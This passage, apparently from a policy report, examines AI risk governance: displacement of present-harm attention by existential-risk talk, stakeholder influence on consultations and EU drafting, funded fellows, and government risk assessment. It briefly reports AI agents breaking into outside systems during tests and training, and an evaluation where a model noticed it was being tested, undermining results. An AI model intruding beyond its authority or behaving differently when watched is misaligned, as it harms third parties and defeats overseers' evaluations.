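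The journal *Nature* made the argument more bluntly in a 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes this, arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious discussion. This is a good reason not to ignore catastrophic risk, but it does not show how many of a minister's 20 AI specialists should work on it, which is the question that matters for displacement.

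*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from the harms AI causes today. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have produced the investment, which may then have produced the fear. More investment also need not reduce efforts to address current harms, since a government could respond to a boom by hiring more inspectors.

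In another version of this view, the prominence of technology executives draws attention away from current harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could have this effect, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent. An executive can also resist regulation without mentioning extinction, for instance by warning that a new law would drive investment abroad.

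### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether stories about catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research service, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

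One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

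The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate risks. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

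In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses produces some striking results by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it was not an exact repetition.

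These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for worry, so that fearing extinction makes them worry less about deepfakes. Each participant saw only five headlines, so the results can't show what years of such headlines would do. The three main measures also let people rate everything as serious, so they don't show how people would set priorities under a limited budget, as a finance ministry must.

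Public concern and official attention also differ. In the week of the Bletchley summit, news reports said that one in three Britons feared AI could take their job, but the organisers had chosen misuse and loss of control as the summit's subjects. In a later test of campaign messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise its 1,063 respondents, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Hoes and Gilardi experiments as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals from present harms, but says they do not settle whether it affects agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

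### What the state committees wrote about

The study of American state committees is better evidence about officials, because it examines documents that official bodies published. As described earlier, none of the 18 reports discussed AI systems with goals of their own, and only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The reports should dwell on catastrophic risk and neglect present harms if the first were displacing the second.

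The committees' treatment of present harms was mixed. The table shows what share of the AI Risk Repository's research documents, and what share of the committee reports, mention each risk at least once.

| Risk | Research documents | Committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Loss or leakage of private information | 59% | 44% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
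| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |

The committees mentioned discrimination, fraud and poor jobs about as often as researchers did. They said much less about the concentration of power, environmental harm and loss of human agency. The reports do not discuss rogue AI, so that topic cannot have crowded these subjects out.

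Enthusiasm for AI is a more likely explanation. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply each of 18 reports discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. A report got no points for leaving the subject out, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion, so each area could score up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The committees described benefits in agriculture but no risks. Across all areas, the gap between benefits and risks was much too large to attribute to chance.

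Of the 18 committees, 11 wanted economic growth and 10 wanted to improve government services with AI, although 15 also said they wanted to govern it responsibly. New Jersey's committee rejected the view that the state should wait until generative AI was better understood, saying the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". The researchers found almost no discussion of slowing or refusing AI adoption.

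The comparison has other methodological weaknesses besides the uneven choice of documents noted earlier. One researcher, in discussion with colleagues, matched the risks in the reports to the repository's categories and counted a single sentence as a mention. The study used a lenient cut-off for statistical significance when comparing particular risks. The gap on human agency met it, but the gaps on environmental harm and concentration of power did not.

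The committees also wrote before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies during tests. Vermont's report is from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the others are from 2023 to 2025. States also have narrow powers over weapons and national security, and a committee may reasonably leave those subjects to the federal government. Those limits do not fully explain the committees' silence, since California's legislators tried to regulate the most capable models in 2024. But state committees were never the most likely place to find catastrophic risk crowding out other subjects.

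### Where displacement could still happen

Catastrophic risk could more plausibly have displaced attention to present harms in national governments that had to find money and parliamentary time for it. In Britain in 2023, Sunak said he had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the safety institute. Donelan told the parliamentary committee that December that the government had given £2 million to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of existing regulators.

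Parliamentary time was also short. In March 2023 the government said in a policy paper that it expected to legislate to make existing regulators take account of principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. A person might turn to these regulators over a biased hiring tool. By December Donelan was saying there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why the government could not pass a single-clause bill to create the duty. She replied that it would be peculiar to legislate on that one aspect of AI, and that the government first needed to understand the risks.

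A critic could fairly say that the study of frontier models had become a reason to postpone a modest law about ordinary ones. But Donelan also said she did not want to stifle innovation, which would have counted against the bill even without any mention of rogue AI. The two sums of money are not a full comparison either, because regulators have their own budgets. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said regulators mostly had the legal powers they needed and that data protection law, for example, already required fairness and non-discrimination. If she was right, it made sense to spend new money on a danger that no existing body covered.

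Governments can also mention present harms but reserve their detailed rules for catastrophic risk. CSIS described President Biden's 2023 executive order as a sprawling document that was specific about only a few issues, one of which was biosecurity. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had to meet reporting requirements at a lower threshold of computing power than other models. The order also dealt with discrimination and jobs, so catastrophic risk did not displace present harms from its list of topics, though it may have displaced them from its precise obligations.

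Later summits provide a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe had been keeping present harms off the agenda. If it had, those harms should have received more attention once that talk died down. But they got little attention in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration concentrated on access, skills and growth. Both summits suggest that economic ambition draws attention away from present harms at least as much as fear of catastrophe does. If critics persuade a government to stop talking about extinction, it may turn to investment rather than present harms.

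The British safety institute studied both present harms and the risks of advanced AI until February 2025, when the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias. The change displaced work on a present harm within a single organisation, although the government was by then presenting the institute's work as national security. Records of how many staff worked on bias before and after the change, and what they did next, would show how much work on present harms was lost.

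## How much industry, academics and civil society sway what officials write

Campaigners who object to closed guest lists assume that the guests change what officials write. This is hard to check, because records almost never show what officials would have written without them. The evidence is strongest for written submissions, which many governments publish, and weaker for seats on expert groups and for drafting sessions. It is weakest for advisers whose salaries come from outside government, because they do most of their work in private.

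### Written submissions to American agencies

An American agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information, often before they have a proposal. Anyone can respond to either. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned that this openness can give well-resourced participants an advantage, because they can submit large volumes of technical material. She called this information capture.

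Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this influence in 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They chose only cases where the agency later published a response, such as guidance or a report. They gathered 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals. Removing unreadable files and near-identical letters from mass campaigns left 2,664 comments.

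The researchers used a language model to extract the citations from each comment and checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for the different forms of citation on a standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and compared six types of commenter. Longer comments cite more, so their statistical model held length constant. They estimated that a comment twice as long would have about 2.4 times as many citations.

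| Commenter | All citations at equal length (business = 1) | Research articles at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that came from the commenter's own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | About 1 | 2% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | About 3 | 14% |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 40% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | About 6 | 16% |
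| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not given |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with a firm writing informally about its experience and its association making legal arguments to the agency.

More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited something their own organisation had produced, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions, so self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in any one sector.

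Tran and colleagues' figures show that universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, although their discussion says businesses did so most. Businesses stood out because 64 per cent of the in-house research they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and unreviewed papers are common in this field, making up 42 per cent of all the research that commenters cited.

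These results count against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies bury an agency in references. They are weak evidence of who had more influence. A company can tell an agency that a proposed test would delay a product by a year, and the agency may weaken the test even if the company cites nothing. Companies also employ lobbyists, and their executives testify to Congress. Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for, and many of the 40 cases have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not test whether the evidence changed anything.

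### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke. When people disagree over values and the facts are uncertain, an expert can act as an issue advocate, who uses evidence to narrow the choice towards a preferred policy, or as an honest broker, who tries to widen the choice or at least keep it open.

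If an agency asks whether developers should have to test their models before release, an advocate of testing might cite papers on dangers that tests have caught. An honest broker would add papers on what tests miss, and would set out liability, licensing and voluntary testing as alternatives, with the likely effects of each.

Using Pielke's scheme of roles, Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers, because these organisations cited many sources of every type, and businesses as issue advocates. They place universities and government bodies closer to the science arbiter, who answers factual questions. These classifications go well beyond the data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supported, and a campaign group can cite court rulings, official statistics and journal articles all in favour of one ban.

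Other research shows how easily citations can serve advocacy. Opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not been peer-reviewed or that had conflicts of interest. A study of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks found that only 5 per cent were cited by both political sides. Officials can still learn a good deal from advocates, as long as someone competent argues each side.

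### Whether comments change rules

Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, he found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If he is right, measuring corporate influence by how often an agency mentions companies will overestimate it.

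An earlier Mercatus Center paper, *When Will They Listen?*, looks more encouraging for commenters. On rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. The 42 per cent is a share of issues and Love's two-thirds is a share of citations, so the figures are not directly comparable. Both studies suggest that agencies are more likely to clarify a rule in response to a comment than to change the policy.

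Researchers disagree about who benefits when agencies change their minds. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that it did. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This favours organisations that employ specialists, including companies, universities and the larger charities.

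None of these studies of influence is specifically about AI. Much of the official consultation on AI has also been through requests for information, which include no draft rule to compare with a final one.

### Consultations in three countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, the United States and Colombia consulted the public on AI. They classified everyone whose reply the governments published, then looked for evidence that officials had used the replies. The American consultation concerned open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download.

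| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open models | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Time allowed | Nine weeks in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
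| Charities and other civil society organisations | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Who replied to these consultations is more informative than how many did. Aaronson and Moreno emphasise that less than 1 per cent of each population replied, but that is a poor test because almost no consultation on a technical subject would pass it. Colombia's ministry heard mainly from academics, and from only three civil society organisations. It opened the consultation two days after releasing its draft, and the announcement did not include the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. In the United States, individuals sent most of the replies, but the consultation had nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

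Australian officials made the most effort, holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables, though they did not publish the attendees' names. The consultation overlapped with the release of a public inquiry's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part, even though the consultation was about AI policy in general.

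The three governments also handled the replies differently. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. In the United States, the agency in charge said it had listened to concerns but did not show how those concerns had influenced its report.

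That report, published in July 2024, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Anonymous individuals who commented had strongly supported open models, as had Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its own. The officials reached a conclusion that many commenters wanted, but possibly for other reasons. Carpenter identified this difficulty in research on capture, and it applies equally to claims that the public was heard.

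The Australian government published an interim response in January 2024 that linked concerns to planned measures and discussed particular submissions, including those of the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024, to advise on safeguards, which many respondents had wanted. Aaronson and Moreno still give Australia the same rating as the other two countries, arguing that none of the three really changed its policies because of the comments. That seems harsh, since a reader can trace an argument from the Australian submissions to an official decision, even if the government might have appointed advisers anyway.

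Replies to the European Union's draft AI Act show another reason why officials find consultations hard to use. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, respondents in the 302 replies that Bakiner studied disagreed about the nature of AI and its relationship with society, how far law can or should guide technology, and whether lawmakers should intervene in scientific debates at all. An official can add a definition or delete a reporting duty on request, but it is much harder to amend a draft for someone who rejects its premise. Respondents who accept the official frame therefore have an advantage before anybody weighs their arguments.

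### Seats on the European expert group

A member of an expert group can propose wording, object to what others propose and threaten to resign. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 seats, half the total. Ten members came from organisations concerned with consumer protection and civil rights, and four were experts in ethics.

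Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. One of its employees was a member, it belonged to the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on its supervisory board. No member was an academic expert on data protection.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, gave the best-known account of what followed. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. Metzinger says industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The final guidelines,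 published in April 2019, contained neither that term nor the word "non-negotiable".

Pachl supported this account, saying that industry members wanted to play down the risks and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger had already complained in public before the guidelines came out. He called them "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), his slides for a meeting at the European Parliament. He later described the exercise as ethics washing, by which he meant that companies encourage debate about ethics to delay or prevent law.

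Other participants described the guidelines more favourably. Orgalim, a European industry association with a seat in the group, welcomed them in its position paper as a set of "consensual ethical principles". DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*, an account from inside the group, treats "red lines" and "critical concerns" as almost the same thing and says the group had considered them from the outset, though it accepts that the guidelines describe them only in very general terms. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, presented the guidelines in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a comprehensive framework and as one stage in a "continuous journey" towards suitable governance.

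These replies do not contradict Metzinger on the main fact, which is that the group kept the subjects he had worked on but presented them as matters for concern instead of prohibitions. They differ with him over how much that mattered in a voluntary document. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

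The group also removed a section on long-term risks, under pressure from academics. Metzinger and others had written about systems that might become independent of their makers or develop consciousness, which they considered very unlikely but unwise to ignore. Haggstrom (2019) says in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he worked with Metzinger on text the group did not adopt. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed. The group reduced them to a footnote, which said that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

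Some people insisted on cutting the document's firmest language on present harms, and others insisted on cutting most of its language on catastrophic risk. A government can keep companies from leading an expert group by choosing academics to lead it, as California did in 2024 for its working group on frontier models, but it still has to decide which academics to choose.

The timetable probably gave larger organisations a further advantage. According to AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, the public had from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019 to comment on the draft guidelines. The group was due to finish them that March and publish its policy recommendations in mid-2019. A company with a Brussels office can keep up with such a schedule more easily than a small charity. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, asked for money and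 other resources so that civil society could help test the guidelines (Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*).

Industry's success over the wording did not last. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and asked governments to define red lines in discussion with interested parties. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum helped to found, summarises them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's member of the group, still found the text vague on safeguards and enforcement, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*.

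The Commission then published a policy paper on AI in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that they had read about it in the press, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf" (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*). But they also praised the paper's strongest proposal, compulsory checks on high-risk AI before anyone could sell it in Europe. Digitaleurope, by contrast, had seen little need for stricter laws.

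Four years later the AI Act banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition, both of which had been on Metzinger's list. The Act shows that companies with half the seats on an advisory body could weaken its guidelines without controlling the law that followed. It does not prove that Metzinger won the argument, because campaigners, members of the European Parliament and national governments had all argued over the bill by then.

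### Drafting the European code of practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see a structural tension between the binding law and the voluntary code. The Commission wanted a code strict enough to give the law some meaning but acceptable enough for companies to sign.

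In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and researchers, to draft the code instead of asking companies to write it. They worked in four groups. Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session. Participants could attend meetings and comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what to change.

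Companies that provide general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access and argued that it had helped weaken the code. The groups said that most civil society participants had to compete for attention in large online meetings.

Treating providers differently had a legal basis. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The drafters also had a practical reason, because they needed to know whether a company could carry out a proposed test. Neither reason required closing the workshops to observers. If officials had published a full record of each workshop, outsiders could have compared the companies' requests with the next draft.

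The list of risks changed considerably between the first draft and the final text.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a separate list of risks for possible consideration |
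| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and assess any they identify as systemic |

Civil society groups objected strongly to the third draft. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that month because it thought the draft neglected the threat to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were making requirements optional when legislators had meant them to be compulsory. The final text partly addressed these objections. Companies could no longer ignore risks to fundamental rights, although they kept considerable discretion over which of those risks counted as systemic.

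Companies were complaining at the same time. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta called the draft code's requirements unworkable, and Kent Walker of Google called the code a step in the wrong direction. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went well beyond the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, including those on copyright.

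Each side had a reason to ask for more than it expected, so complaints from both do not show that the drafters struck the right balance. The decision to drop the duty on discrimination is more useful evidence, but it has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have persuaded the chairs to drop it because it would have been difficult to meet. The chairs of the safety groups may have favoured the risks they knew best. Or they may have followed the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Helping to design a pathogen takes a very capable model, but even an old and simple one can discriminate against job applicants.

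The legal explanation has some force but must be incomplete, because the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the chairs were working under it when they put discrimination on the main list in November. Something persuaded them to read it more narrowly by March. After the protests, they gave fundamental rights a firmer place again. Civil society probably had some effect here, mainly by objecting in public with legislators' support. Its seats in the working groups had not prevented the narrower reading.

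The catastrophic risks stayed in every draft of the code. Bengio and other academics supported including them, and several of the largest developers already tested for them under their own policies. For those companies, this part of the code required less new work than studying discrimination across every use of a model. Academics and companies may therefore have supported the same provisions for different reasons, which makes it very hard to say whose influence the text reflects.

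### Advisers paid by outside funders

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy supported, had placed them there. Open Philanthropy is a foundation whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

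Critics feared that the fellows would direct lawmakers towards catastrophic risk and away from present harms. They also worried about licensing rules that would suit large developers. Open Philanthropy had links to two of these developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

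Horizon replied that it was non-partisan and did not direct its fellows' work. Its defenders could also point out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices as fellows since 1973. Members of Congress have small staffs, and few of their employees know much about machine learning. An office that accepts a fellow gets expertise it could not otherwise afford, and the member still decides how to vote.

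This answers the suggestion that a foundation was giving orders, but not the worry about selection. A foundation that believes in catastrophic risk can fund a programme that attracts people who share the belief, and nobody then has to tell them what to write. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made the same point about companies. A fellow who drafts a senator's questions for a hearing can also help set the agenda without recommending a law.

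Technology companies also supported fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in the Senate. Companies that would be subject to any future AI law were thus supporting staff in the chamber that would debate it. The AAAS stood between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon stood between Open Philanthropy and the fellows it funded. Anyone who thinks this arrangement protects fellows' independence in one case should probably accept that it does in the other.

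The British dispute was about people the government had brought in. Politico reported in September 2023 that researchers and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were influencing Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Many of the movement's supporters consider preventing human extinction a priority, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the safety institute. Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and its early partners included ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk.

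The government said in its defence that it needed people who understood the models. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, his department had just one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. The advisory board was also broader than the criticism implied, with members including the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, a senior doctor and Bengio. But it had no representative of workers or of people subject to automated decisions, so its breadth does not address the objection that civil society groups raised before Bletchley.

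Some of these people faced the same argument in later jobs. When the American government made Christiano head of safety at its own institute in April 2024, press reports said that some staff at the parent agency objected to his links with effective altruism. He was plainly qualified, having helped to invent one of the main methods for training chatbots from human feedback. His critics thought his views on catastrophe would affect the science, not that a funder controlled him.

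Outcomes since 2023 do not suggest that outside funders gained control of policy. The Congress in which the first fellows worked ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law for advanced AI. The Trump administration then turned against many of the ideas that critics had associated with the fellows. In Britain, the institute still works on biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the early advisers wanted, but this does not show that they influenced it, because an institute that took its priorities from the intelligence agencies would do the same work.

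Influence on smaller decisions is harder to rule out. A fellow may have changed a witness list, the wording of a question or a paragraph in a briefing, and offices rarely keep public records of such changes. Researchers could compare a congressional office's bills and hearing questions before and after a fellow arrived, and with those of similar offices that had no fellow. Members who ask for an AI fellow are probably already interested in AI, so researchers would need to account for that. Until someone does this, the public will know very little about what difference these advisers made, although it knows who paid for many of them.

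## Whether governments can define the risks without frontier developers

Companies influence official texts through submissions, committee seats and fellowships, so a government that wants its own account of AI risk might try to write one without them. Some governments, such as Singapore's and Australia's, may have little choice because no frontier developer is based in their country. A government may also choose to leave developers off a committee, wherever they are based. These situations raise different problems, since a country with no developer of its own can still invite foreign ones to every meeting.

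A country can also have close contact with a developer based elsewhere. OpenAI decided to open a Sydney office partly to work more closely with policymakers (Dudley-Nicholson, *OpenAI to open Sydney office as ChatGPT use surges in Australia*). Correspondence released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that the company sent officials a draft schedule for the launch of its OpenAI for Australia programme and offered to take their suggestions. But OpenAI trains its models and keeps its main records abroad, where Australian inspectors have little reach.

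### What a government loses and gains

Without developers' help, a government usually cannot test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. It does not see the results of the company's own tests, and it may never learn that a test went wrong. Many governments could not make full use of this access and information even if they had it. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

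In return, the government gets an account from people who have no product to defend, and it can start from its own country's problems. In Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, Margaret Sheil, the academy's policy secretary, names bushfires, floods, biosecurity and care for an ageing population among the country's biggest challenges, and says they are not the priorities of the companies building AI. (The academy wants more public money for research computing, so it has an interest too.)

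In 2024, an Australian Senate committee assessed AI risks with little cooperation from developers. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes the committee's complaint about "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" on subjects such as copyright, personal data and market power. The committee still described the risks to workers from automated surveillance and scheduling, and recommended that the law define all general-purpose models as high-risk. With more knowledge of individual models, it might have recommended a narrower category, although it might also have decided that the companies' evasiveness justified such a broad one.

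The public may find it easier to trust an account of the risks written without AI companies. In an August 2026 survey, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). People this wary may discount a developer's reassurance even when it is accurate, though the survey did not cover whom they would believe instead.

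### What outsiders can check

How much a government needs developers depends on the claim it wants to make.

| Claim | Who can check it without the developer | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI products are harming people now | Courts, doctors, police, statisticians | The number of users affected, which company logs might show |
| A model on sale gives dangerous or biased answers | Anyone with an account | What the model does without its safeguards |
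| Someone could retrain an openly released model to do harm | Laboratories with enough computing power | How many people have already done so |
| An unreleased model can break into computers | Almost nobody | The test results and the conditions of the test |
| An AI agent broke into an outside system during training | The victim, if it notices | Break-ins the victim did not notice |
| Future models will escape human control | Nobody, including the developer | Whether early signs in today's models will last |

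Outsiders can check most claims about present harms. For example, a Tigrinya speaker can spot a dangerous mistranslation without seeing the developer's files. The claims that outsiders find hardest to check mostly concern catastrophic risk, so a government that relies only on public evidence will probably say more about present harms. Readers may then take its report as a judgement about which dangers matter most, when the emphasis partly reflects which dangers the government could study.

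Outsiders can also prove a danger more easily than they can rule one out. One successful attack shows that a model's safeguards can fail, but a better attacker might still succeed after a hundred attempts have failed. To confirm a company's claim that it searched its records and found no accidents, outsiders need access to the records and some idea of how the company searched them.

Outside evaluators may be unable to assess a risk even when they have access to a developer's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's.

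### Singapore as host, Canada as a source of experts

Singapore has no frontier developer but has twice brought together researchers from developers in competing countries. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

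The eight members of the planning committee all listed universities or research institutes as their affiliations. They wrote a consultation draft and revised it over several rounds of participant comments. Eleven of the hundred or so listed contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Such lists can understate companies' presence. For example, Zico Kolter is listed under Carnegie Mellon University, although he also sat on OpenAI's board. Dan Hendrycks is listed under xAI in 2025 and under the Center for AI Safety in 2026.

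Companies made up roughly a tenth of the contributors and did not write the first draft. Song and colleagues argue that rivals have reasons to cooperate on some safety research, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. By this argument, a small country like Singapore can play a useful role, because neither American nor Chinese researchers need fear that it is gathering secrets for a national champion. The 2025 list includes people from OpenAI and Tsinghua University, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

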